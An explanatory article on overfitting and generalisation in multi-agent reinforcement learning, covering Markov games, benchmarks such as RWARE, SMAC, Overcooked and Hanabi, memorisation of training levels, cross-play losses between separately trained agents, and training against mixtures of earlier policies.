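# Overfitting and generalisation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

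## What do agents learn when they are trained together in one environment?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn to make decisions by trial and error in a shared environment. Typical applications are board games and video games, teams of warehouse robots, self-driving cars and automated trading. The agents usually learn in a single environment with one fixed set of other agents, and their developers usually test them under the same conditions. Agents overfit when they learn behaviour that works only under those conditions. They generalise when what they learned also works on another map, with another teammate or against another opponent.

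### One learner

Reinforcement learning with a single agent runs as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is what its sensors detect of the environment's current state, and picks an action. The action changes the state, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. One run of this loop from a starting state to an end is an episode. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action.

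The return is the total reward collected in an episode. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *t* steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

Training typically starts from a policy that acts at random. The algorithm tries actions, records the returns that follow, and shifts probability towards the actions that did better, without a list of correct actions to learn from. Its data come from the agent's own behaviour, so they contain many examples of the situations the agent often reaches but leave out any it never reaches.

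### Several learners

When there are several agents, each of them acts at every step, and the combination of their actions (the joint action) determines what happens next. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought the standard model of this situation into the field in 1994. His complaint about the single-agent mathematics was that it treats everyone else as part of the environment, and so as "fixed in their behavior". Littman's agents could see the whole state. The version in general use now drops that assumption. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it the partially observable Markov game, while Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the field's first full textbook, prefer "partially observable stochastic game" for the same object. It consists of

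G = (I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, {Ωᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, μ, γ)

and a warehouse with robots in it makes the symbols easier to read:

- I = {1, …, n} is the set of agents, one for each robot.
- S is the set of states. A state s records where every robot and shelf stands and which shelves are on order.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, such as driving forward or turning. One action from each agent gives the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ).
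- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the joint action a turns state s into state s′.
- Rᵢ(s, a, s′) is the reward that agent i gets for that step.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and Oᵢ(oᵢ | a, s′) is the probability that it receives observation oᵢ once the joint action a has led to s′. A robot with a short-range sensor gets only the squares around it.
- μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in state s.
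- γ is the discount factor.

Since one observation shows only part of the state, an agent may need its memory. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) therefore gives the probability of each action aᵢ in the light of hᵢ, everything agent i has observed so far in the episode. What the agent's training tries to raise is its expected return,

Uᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(t) ],

where rᵢ(t) is the reward agent i receives at step t and E stands for the average over all the chance events in the game. Every agent's policy appears on the left-hand side. It makes no sense to ask how good a policy is on its own; one can only ask how good it is in this game, with these co-players (the other agents in the environment). Two quite different changes can therefore spoil a good policy. Someone may alter the game, for instance by moving the shelves, or someone may leave the game alone and replace one of the other robots.

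These games fall into three kinds, depending on their reward functions. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward, as when every robot scores whenever any robot completes a delivery. In a purely competitive, or zero-sum, game, the rewards always add up to zero, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss. Chess is the usual example. All other games are mixed-motive, or general-sum. If each robot scores only for its own deliveries, for example, the robots all benefit from keeping out of each other's way in the aisles, but they compete for the nearest orders.

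### Ways of learning together

The simplest approach is independent learning: each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards, and ignores the fact that the other agents are agents at all. Albrecht and colleagues write out what this does to the problem. In the easier case where everyone sees the full state, agent i in effect faces an environment with the transition probabilities

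Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all agents other than i, the sum runs over every combination of those actions, and the product runs over every other agent j. The co-players' policies have become part of the physics. While they are still learning, that physics keeps shifting, which can make training unstable. An opening in chess may win for a while only because the opponent has not yet found the reply. Once training stops, the physics that agent i has adapted to contains one particular set of co-players, and nothing in its data separates their habits from the laws of the environment.

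Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) compared nine algorithms in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* and found that independent learning, though crude, is often competitive with more elaborate methods.

Self-play can mean any training in which all the agents use the same learning algorithm. More narrowly, it means training a policy directly against itself, so that it learns to exploit its own weaknesses and then to remove them. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way in the early 1990s, as AlphaZero later did for chess, shogi and Go. Some systems add past versions of the agent to the pool of opponents. The term is also used in testing, where a self-play score measures how well agents do with copies of themselves or with the agents they trained alongside. Training for cooperative agents often comes close to the narrow sense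 unintentionally, because developers commonly give the whole team a single network, with an identity number as an extra input, to reduce the training needed. Each agent's partners then run the same network as it does.

A third arrangement, centralised training with decentralised execution, uses the full information available in simulators, where most training happens. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) explain in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* that the learning algorithm may use the full state and every agent's history, but each finished policy may use only its own agent's history. One common design pairs the policy with a second network, the critic, which receives the full state and estimates the expected return. The algorithm compares that estimate with what actually happened to judge whether an action was better or worse than usual. Developers discard the critic after training.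 *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) treats fully separate training as the exception among the games it covers. The extra information helps agents coordinate, but it covers only the environment and team they train with.

### Four test worlds

Much of the evidence on overfitting comes from a handful of simulated environments.

Papoudakis and colleagues released the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), a grid on which robots must find requested shelves, carry them to a workstation and bring them back. Each robot observes only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it and earns a reward only for a completed delivery, so an untrained robot acting at random almost never earns one. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) used three of RWARE's hard tasks and attributed their difficulty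 to the rare rewards, the very limited view, and robots obstructing each other in narrow passages.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game about a shared kitchen, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks try to serve as many soups as they can, earning a joint reward of 20 for each. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps and pour the soup into a dish. The study used five kitchen layouts, including a cramped room where the cooks easily collide and a divided kitchen where neither can serve a dish alone.

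Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. The team must build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25, and players may communicate only through a limited supply of hints about colour or rank. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) explains that the hints are too few to identify every card, so good players also read meaning into the choice of hint. Such a reading can be a convention, which is an arbitrary choice that works only if all the players have made the same one.

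The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, consists of 14 small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent with a limited field of view controls each soldier on one side, and the game's built-in script controls the enemy. The usual measure is the win rate.

### Overfitting, and why the usual test misses it

Overfitting is easiest to see in a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose one learns to distinguish dogs from cats using a training set of labelled photographs. A large network can label every training photograph correctly by memorising incidental details, such as the lawn behind most of the dogs. To detect this, the developers set other photographs aside before training and use them as a test set. If the program labels 99% of the training photographs correctly and 70% of the test photographs, it has overfitted, and the 29-point difference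 is its generalisation gap.

Reinforcement learning does not separate training data from test data by default. Developers periodically pause training, let the agents play some episodes in the same environment, and report the average return. In the comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues, each algorithm went through 41 such evaluations of 100 episodes on most tasks, and the main reported result was its highest average return in any evaluation. This is a reasonable way to find out which algorithm learns a given task best, but it is close to useless as a check for overfitting because the test episodes come from the same source as the training episodes. In a warehouse task, the requested shelf may vary at random, but the map and the teammates stay the same.

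Battles in SMAC always start with the same units in the same places. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained agents that received no information about the battlefield, only their own identity number and the current time step. Such agents can only learn which actions to take at which time step. On several maps they won as often as agents with normal observations. On others they lost more but still won often, and they failed completely on only four. A high win rate on many of the maps was therefore no evidence that ordinary SMAC agents had learned anything more, although the result does not prove that they had memorised their moves.

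Testing agents only against their training opponents can also hide overfitting, a problem that dates from the field's beginnings. Littman trained a player against a randomly moving opponent in a simple football game on a four-by-five grid. The player won 99.4% of its completed games against that opponent, 26.1% against a simple hand-written strategy, and none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. The last result is partly due to the algorithm, since it can learn only predictable policies and every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence. The drop to 26.1% is stronger evidence of overfitting, because the hand-written strategy had not been trained against any opponent.

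Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, named weak generalisation, even to small variations, as a key obstacle to wider use of reinforcement learning. In their view, the problem is worse with several agents because team size may change and each agent must also cope with co-players it has not met.

Agents that have trained together until they deliver shelves reliably in a small warehouse can fail in a larger one, even though the task and their controls are the same. *Task Generalisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, 2022) tested this in RWARE by moving trained agents to a larger warehouse without further training. None delivered more than a few shelves. They got stuck because what they observed there differed too much from what they had observed in training.

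## Why does a policy trained in one environment fail when the environment changes?

The warehouse robots that got stuck had a new map but the same teammates. Agents that act alone fail in the same way, and most of the experiments that explain such failures used a single agent. These experiments point to several causes, which often occur together. A policy may have memorised what to do in the situations it met in training, or it may receive inputs unlike any it was trained on. It may not use its observations, or it may act as though the environment were fully known when training left it uncertain.

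### Memorised actions

If an agent meets few situations in training, a large network can store a separate answer for each instead of learning a rule that covers them all. Both earn the same return in training.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) argue in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that memorisation is nearly inevitable in simple simulators. A simulator is a deterministic program whose only source of chance is the random seed, a number that fixes how an episode starts and any later chance events. An agent that trains on few seeds sees few starting states. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of training seeds and tested the agents on 100 other seeds. In one task, a simulated arm had to throw a ball into a box whose position depended on the seed. Agents with very few training seeds overfitted, but those with five or more could hit boxes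 in new positions. The researchers then put five boxes in the scene, only one of which earned a reward, and told the agent which one it was. In this version, even 100 training seeds were too few to close the gap between training and test performance. With a single seed, test performance rose a little early in training and then fell as the policy overfitted to its one starting state.

To test directly for memorisation, researchers divided the possible states into three regions and, with a set probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random factor between −1 and 1. The factors stayed the same for each seed but differed between seeds, so an agent could only memorise them. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, agents trained on one seed learned the arbitrary rewards. Agents trained on 100 seeds could not, and learned the true reward instead, until the researchers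 scrambled every region and left no true reward to learn. Training on more seeds helped here because it made memorising the arbitrary rewards harder than learning the true one.

Video games show the scale of the problem better because a program can generate any number of levels (concrete instances of an environment, such as maps). *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) trained agents on a single level of a simple Zelda game. The agents scored close to the maximum on that level, but on other levels they often scored lower than a policy that acts at random. Training on four levels instead of one raised the test scores only slightly.

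In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) built a platform game called CoinRun to find out how many training levels an agent needs to generalise to new ones. A character starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The researchers trained each agent for 256 million time steps, on either a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or an unlimited supply. They then tested the agents zero-shot, meaning without further training, on levels from the same generator that they had not trained on.

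| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved when held out | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | none |

These figures are for the deeper of two network designs. The shallower one did worse. After training on 4,000 levels, it solved 90% of them but only 78% of the held-out ones. The deeper design generalised better on nearly every training set, so overfitting cannot be blamed simply on the size of the network.

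The number of levels an agent needs also depends heavily on the task. Agents trained on 1,000 randomly generated mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. The gap disappeared only with somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 training mazes. More training levels closed the gap in both games with the same algorithm and training objective, so this kind of memorisation comes from a lack of data.

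CoinRun's test levels differ from its training levels in many ways at once, so a failure there does not reveal which difference caused it. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) changed one thing at a time. They rebuilt the Atari game Amidar, in which a player moves along a grid of lines, scores for each line segment it fills in by crossing it for the first time, and must avoid five enemies. In the original game, every episode starts from the same position with no segments filled in. They trained an agent on this game until it scored well, then filled in a single segment before the start. Although this change, if anything, puts the player closer to completing the level, the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude.

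The agent also did very badly when the researchers filled in up to four segments or moved the player's starting position. It mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had crossed a single segment. To check whether the altered games were simply harder, Witty and colleagues trained other agents on them from the start. These agents reached 77% of the normal score with segments filled in and 90% with random starting positions, so the policy caused most of the drop in score.

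Further training on the original game slightly worsened the agent's performance on the altered ones. Making its experience more varied, by starting each training episode with 50 random actions, nearly doubled its rewards in the altered games. Variety in the training data also mattered more than its amount in the experiments with random seeds and CoinRun.

Witty and colleagues tested one family of algorithms on one game, Amidar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to 33 Atari games with HackAtari, a set of more than 224 variations. Most of the variations make the game easier, so a human player should do at least as well as before. An agent whose score falls on an easier game has probably learned a shortcut that happened to work in the original.

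### Inputs outside the training range

A neural network is a mathematical function fitted to particular inputs, and training does little to determine its output for inputs far from these. Witty and colleagues found signs of this inside the Amidar network. They recorded the activity of its last layer and measured how far each altered game lay from anything in the training data. The agent did worst in the games farthest from that data.

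The distance between the training environment and a changed one depends on how the designers encode them. In the same pole-balancing task, Zhang and colleagues gave some agents four numbers describing the position and motion of the cart and pole, and gave others an image of the scene. They saw clear overfitting with the images but none with the numbers.

Schäfer studied the effect of encoding on teams of robots in RWARE, a simulated warehouse. Each robot learned independently with an actor-critic algorithm, and training lasted 50 million time steps. The warehouses had similar layouts, but the height of their shelf blocks could vary. Some teams trained only with blocks of height 8. Others trained with heights from 3 to 10, using domain randomisation, which varies the environment's parameters during training to prevent memorisation of any single version. Schäfer then tested both groups on every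 height from 2 to 15 without further training, so even the teams with varied training met some heights outside their range.

The robots also received observations in one of two encodings, both covering only a limited area around the robot. One included the robot's absolute coordinates in the warehouse, and the other was a small image of the surrounding squares, usually 5 × 5, without coordinates. Robots trained in a warehouse of a single height could not generalise to other heights at all when they received coordinates, but did significantly better with the local image.

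Coordinates could cause this in two ways. Suppose the way to the workstation branches off at row 10, and the robot learns to turn there. In a taller warehouse, the turn may be at row 17, and on the way the network receives row numbers that never occurred in training. In a shorter one, all the row numbers are familiar, but they now mark different places. The local image avoids both problems because the end of an aisle looks much the same wherever it is. Schäfer's explanation, that values outside the training distribution made the policies unstable, covers only the unfamiliar numbers.

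Domain randomisation improved generalisation with either encoding, but only across warehouses that varied about as much as those in training. Changing the network improved generalisation less. A convolutional network, which scans an image with the same small filters at every position, gave no clear benefit by itself, though it allowed robots to learn from a wider view of 11 × 11 squares. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next, raised returns in all warehouses, not specifically in new ones.

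None of this was enough for the larger warehouse with a different layout, where the robots got stuck. Schäfer then tried fine-tuning, or further training in the new environment. One group trained for 50 million steps in smaller warehouses and then 50 million in the larger one, while a comparison group trained for all 100 million in the larger one. After about 20 million steps of fine-tuning, the first group earned significantly higher returns. These robots could deliver almost nothing when they first arrived, yet they had learned something reusable, so a very low zero-shot score does not show that a policy has learned nothing general.

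Schäfer presented these results as preliminary, and they come from one algorithm in one simulator. They suggest that this failure, too, is mostly due to a lack of data, in this case a lack of variety rather than quantity. Another 50 million steps at height 8 would never produce the row numbers of a warehouse with height 15. A good encoding reduces the variety needed in training because it makes new warehouses look more like the ones used in training.

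### Policies that ignore their observations

In some environments, a policy can succeed without using its observations. If every episode starts in the same state and each action always has the same effect, the state at any moment depends only on the actions so far. A fixed list of actions can then be as good as any other policy, and the only input it needs is the current time step. Engineers call such a policy open-loop, and one that responds to its observations closed-loop.

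Researchers met this problem early on in Atari games. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for single-agent experiments, describes how the original Atari test environment was deterministic and so rewarded agents that memorised sequences of actions. "Sticky actions" were introduced to prevent this. With a certain probability, the environment repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one, so a memorised sequence soon stops matching the state of the game. In *Dopamine*'s comparison, sticky actions typically lowered scores but did not change the ranking of the two tested algorithms.

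Such noise prevents an agent from relying on a fixed list of actions, but the agent can still memorise a map. Cobbe and colleagues report that a 2018 study of mazes by Zhang, Vinyals, Munos and Bengio found that sticky actions and random starting positions often failed to prevent overfitting. This makes sense if an agent can store the right action for every square of its training mazes, because it will still have a stored action if noise pushes it onto a different square.

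The StarCraft battles in SMAC have the same weakness as the early Atari games, so the time-step-only agents of Ellis and colleagues could win often. Ordinary agents win almost every battle on most SMAC maps. On four maps (2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane), the time-step-only agents' win rates were indistinguishable from those of ordinary agents trained with the same algorithm. The difference was large on other maps, such as one with 27 marines against 30. The time-step-only agents failed completely on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

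The choice of algorithm affected these results. Ellis and colleagues used MAPPO, an actor-critic method, and QMIX, which estimates the value of each agent's actions and combines the estimates into a value for the team. On a map with two allied units against 64 enemies, agents that saw only the time step learned nothing with MAPPO but performed well with QMIX. If such agents fail with one algorithm, that is therefore weak evidence that the map requires agents to observe anything more.

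The agents also had some information about their surroundings, because the environment gave them a list of the actions available at each moment. An attack is available only if the enemy is within range, so an agent could tell from the list whether a target was nearby. This makes the result somewhat less striking, although the list contains far less information than the usual observations, which include the health and position of nearby units.

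In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues took QMIX teams that had been trained with observations and won almost every battle. They trained another network to reproduce the teams' estimates of future return, but hid every feature of the battlefield from it. The network's error was only 5–10% of the average estimate for most of the episode and peaked at around 15%. The estimates were predictable even on maps where agents that saw only the time step had failed completely, which suggests that these battles, too, follow nearly the same course each time.

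SMACv2, a new version of the SMAC benchmark, randomises each soldier's type and starting position before every episode, so neither can be predicted. In some battles the two sides start in mirrored positions, and in others the enemies surround the agents' team. SMACv2 also gives each type of soldier its own sight range and attack range, where SMAC used the same values for all.

On SMACv2, time-step-only agents did not learn a good policy on any map. Ordinary agents also found it harder, winning roughly half their battles when both sides had equal numbers and very few when the enemy had more soldiers, especially with 20 against 23. Training and test battles come from the same generator with the same probabilities, so a good score shows that agents can handle new combinations of familiar soldiers and positions, but not that they could handle a new type of soldier.

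Ellis and colleagues also noticed that SMAC's agents needed little information from their teammates. Agents could see further than they could shoot, and enemies started close by, so most of what mattered to an agent was already in its view. An optional extension of SMACv2 hides each enemy from every agent except the first to see it. Agents nearly solved some of these battles without the hiding, but struggled to reach even modest win rates with it.

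Later work has found related weaknesses in other benchmarks. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 cooperative scenarios, including Overcooked, Hanabi and a set of StarCraft-style battles. In principle these tasks require memory, because each agent sees only part of the state. The researchers compared pairs of policies trained under matched conditions, one with a recurrent network and one that reacted only to the current observation. The recurrent policies did reliably better in only 43% of the scenarios. All the policies drew on past observations to some extent, but in most cases this did not improve their returns. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) had reported similar problems in three of the same benchmarks.

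This problem is milder than the one in SMAC, because a policy without memory still responds to what it currently observes and may generalise well. But these studies show that a high return on such a benchmark is no evidence of the skill the benchmark was meant to test. Tessera and colleagues used two closely related algorithms, so policies trained with a better method might still benefit from memory where theirs did not.

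In a deterministic battle, a policy that responds to the enemy and one that only counts time steps can earn exactly the same return. The training objective depends only on return, so more training on the same battles would not make agents use what they observe. Varying the training battles gives the policy that responds to the enemy a higher return. SMACv2 kept the old objective, and randomising teams and positions was enough to make the policy that only counts time steps lose.

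### Uncertainty about the environment

Even if a network extracts everything it can from its training levels, uncertainty about many new levels will remain. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that standard training produces the wrong behaviour under this uncertainty, even when the new levels come from the same source as the old.

Their opening example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training for the highest return produces a robot that relies on maps. If it can read only 80% of the maps in new zoos correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, but training has taught it not to, because that was always the worse choice in the training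 zoos.

In a second example, the agent receives an image of a piece of clothing at the start of each episode and has to name the item. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent must guess again on the same image, up to 20 guesses in total. Apart from the repeated guesses, this is ordinary image classification.

An agent might have to label a new image, guessing until it is right. The training data support three labels for this image: shirt with a probability of 60%, coat with 30% and dress with 10%. A standard algorithm learns a policy that always gives the same answer to the same image, so it keeps answering "shirt" even after that turns out to be wrong. In 40% of such episodes it never finds the right answer. An agent that tries the labels in order of probability always finishes within three guesses.

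| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Pick one of the three labels at random each time | about 2 |
| Pick at random with the best fixed probabilities | about 1.7 |
| Try shirt, then coat, then dress | 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 |

The "best fixed probabilities" apply to an agent without memory, which cannot cross off labels that it has already tried. Let p(y) be the probability that y is the correct label and π(y) the probability that the agent guesses it. If y is correct, and ignoring the limit of 20, the agent needs 1/π(y) guesses on average. Over all labels, the expected number of guesses is therefore

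Σ p(y) / π(y).

This sum is smallest when π(y) is proportional to √p(y), which gives 47% for shirt, 33% for coat and 19% for dress. An agent without memory should therefore guess at random, choosing unlikely labels more often than their probabilities suggest. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) notes that even completely random guessing eventually finds the right label, whereas a policy that repeats its mistake never does.

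Ghosh and colleagues used a standard algorithm to train a policy to label images, with 10,000 training images and ten possible labels. The policy could guess again after a mistake. They compared it with two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that ruled out the labels it had already tried. All three performed equally well on the training images, where the first guess was always right, but the learned policy did worst on new images. Its return in training had not depended on how it would make a second guess.

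The general version of the argument uses a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is the single-agent counterpart of the partially observable game defined earlier. Let D be what the agent has experienced in training, and let P(M | D) be the probability, given this experience, that the true environment is M. Imagine that each episode begins with a random draw of M from this distribution, and that nobody tells the agent the result. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP, since what is hidden is a matter of knowledge. The agent may see the complete state, as it does with the clothing images, and still not know how the environment will respond. A policy's expected return at test time is

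J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D),

where J_M(π) is its expected return in environment M. The equation is exact only if the assumptions about which environments were likely before training were correct. In this hidden-environment problem, the best policy generally uses memory, because each reward or failure is a clue to which M it is in. The best policy without memory is generally random to some degree. Standard algorithms that assume a fully known environment aim for neither.

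A policy can be optimal in most of the possible environments and still do badly on average. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of them and loses 200 points per step in the remaining 1%. Always taking this action is optimal in 99% of environments but averages 0.99 − 2.00 = −1.01 points per step. A policy that takes it half the time and otherwise does nothing loses half as much. For a policy without memory, the best action can be one that is optimal in none of the possible environments. Suppose one switch earns 1 point in environment A and loses 2 in B, while another loses 2 in A and earns 1 in B. If A and B are equally likely, each switch loses 0.5 points on average, so the policy should use neither.

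Many algorithms already reward some randomness to encourage exploration. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that making either the agent's choices or the environment more random improved performance on held-out levels more than standard methods from supervised learning did. The epistemic POMDP offers a possible explanation, but it also shows that an agent should act at random only where it is uncertain, because the same amount of randomness everywhere can fail. For example, an agent might face ten forks in a row, with the exit at either the far left or the far right and every other route leading back to the start. A sensible agent picks a direction at random at the first fork and keeps to it, so each attempt has a 50% chance of success. If it also strays with a probability of 10% at each of the other nine forks, its chance falls to 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%.

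Calculating the true distribution over environments is impractical for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels, and penalises each policy for departing from a combination of all four. When there is little evidence, the policies tend to disagree, so the combined policy can still choose among several actions. They tested LEEP on four games with generated levels, using 200 training levels for each game. Earlier work had found large generalisation gaps in these games. LEEP scored higher than a standard algorithm on new levels of three games and about the same on the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, the standard algorithm's performance on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's. LEEP avoided this. Training four policies without the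 penalty also helped, but less. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies are only a crude approximation of all the environments that fit the evidence.

They argue that the training objective is partly at fault. It ranks policies by their return in the training levels, and a network that has learned those levels is no longer uncertain about them. A better network would make fewer wrong first guesses in new levels, but this objective would still not teach it what to do after one. Lack of data is also partly at fault, because it causes the uncertainty about new levels. With enough zoos, the zookeeper would learn to read any map, and CoinRun agents trained on unlimited levels had no generalisation gap. The flaw in the objective therefore matters most when developers cannot generate more levels, for example because the robots have to work in real buildings.

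## Why do agents also overfit to the agents they trained with?

Agents trained as a team can overfit to each other even with an unlimited supply of levels. A generator can give warehouse robots a new map in every episode, but each robot keeps meeting the same teammates. Those teammates are in effect part of its environment, so it can memorise their habits just as it can memorise a map.

### The lever game

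*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a one-move game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they earn its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they earn nothing.

Suppose a pair learns this game by self-play, and both players start by pulling levers at random. Each of the nine levers then earns 0.1 on average and the tenth earns 0.09, so training makes both players less likely to pull the tenth. Once one player happens to favour one of the nine, the other player earns more by pulling it too, and soon both always pull it and score 1, the highest possible score. The nine levers are identical, so the pair's choice among them is a convention, decided by chance early in training.

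When one player from each of two separately trained pairs play together, each has already settled on one of the nine levers, so they choose the same one with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. Testing agents from separate training runs together is called cross-play. Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 random seeds. The self-play pairs scored 1 in training but failed to coordinate with players from other runs.

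Two players who both pulled the 0.9 lever would earn 0.9 every time. Both can pick it without prior agreement because it is the only lever that differs from the rest. Self-play never settles on it, because a pair that trains together can earn more by coordinating on one of the other nine levers. More training would not help, since nine pairs of policies earn the maximum and the training objective scores them equally.

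The 0.9 lever is safe only if both players reason in the same way. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that an agent trained to do well with a population of self-play players would pick at random among the other nine levers. It would earn only 1/9 on average, but the 0.9 lever would earn nothing with these partners. In their more practical example, two robots avoid a collision if both swerve left or both swerve right. Each self-play pair learns one or the other, so robots from different pairs crash half the time.

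### Measuring the loss

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) had already measured this effect in longer games. In its laser tag game, two players move around a small map and fire beams of light. Hitting a player twice tags them, which sends them back to a starting point and earns the shooter 1 point. Tagged players lose no points, so a pair's total score is the number of tags in a 1,000-step episode. Each player sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind.

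The researchers trained pairs of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed. Then they let player 1 from each run play with player 2 from every run, and recorded each pair's average total score over 100 episodes. They arranged the scores in a joint-policy-correlation matrix, with a row for each player 1 and a column for each player 2. Pairs that learned together are on the diagonal, and all other cells contain cross-play scores. With five runs, for example, there are 5 diagonal cells and 20 others. If D̄ is the average score on the diagonal and Ō the average of the other cells, the average proportional loss is

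R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄.

On the smallest map this gives (30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44, or 34.2%. With more than two players, the matrix gains a dimension for each additional player, and each player has its own loss. With four players and five runs, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible teams, only five of which trained together.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested two games in which the players have little need to coordinate. In gathering, the players collect apples that grow back. In pathfind, both earn a point once each has reached its own destination.

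| Game and map | Score, same run | Score, separate runs | Loss | Loss after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

The percentages are as published. For small3, the published average scores imply slightly different losses of 60.7% before the remedy and 13.1% after it, but the pattern is the same.

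Every policy counts towards both averages, so differences in individual skill cannot explain the loss. The map, the rules and the amount of training are also the same for both. The averages differ in whether the two players learned together, which matters only in the game where each player's success depends on what the other does. The loss also grew with the size of the map. A player sees less of the action on a larger map, and presumably has to rely more on the habits it has learned to expect from its partner.

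### Training against mixtures of earlier policies

If a single fixed partner causes the loss, training with several partners should reduce it. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which builds up a collection of policies for each player:

1. Each player starts with one policy, which acts at random.
2. The algorithm simulates every combination of the players' policies and enters the average returns in a payoff table.
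3. From this table it calculates a mixture for each player, which assigns a probability to each of that player's policies.
4. Each player trains a new policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. In every episode, its co-players use policies drawn at random from their mixtures. These policies no longer change, so the learner faces a stable environment.
5. The new policies join the collection, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

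Each new policy is approximately a best response to the mixture, which is the policy that earns the highest return against that mixture. Several older methods are special cases that differ only in the mixture. Independent learning puts all the weight on the co-players' current policies. Fictitious play, a method from game theory, gives all earlier policies equal weight. The double oracle method uses a Nash equilibrium, a set of mixtures in which no player can gain by changing only its own mixture.

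Lanctot and colleagues argue that training against an equilibrium can also cause overfitting, because the learner never trains against the policies the equilibrium leaves out. They therefore gave each policy a minimum probability of γ/(K + 1), where K + 1 is the number of policies in the player's collection and γ sets how much variety to force.

PSRO is slow because each new policy has to relearn the basics, and its payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players. The laser tag experiments used a parallel version, the deep cognitive hierarchy, which fixes the number of policies (called levels) in advance and trains them all at once. Each policy practises with a mixture of co-players from its own level and those below. These co-players are copies that the training processes regularly save to a shared disk. The copies are always slightly out of date, so the method only approximates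 PSRO.

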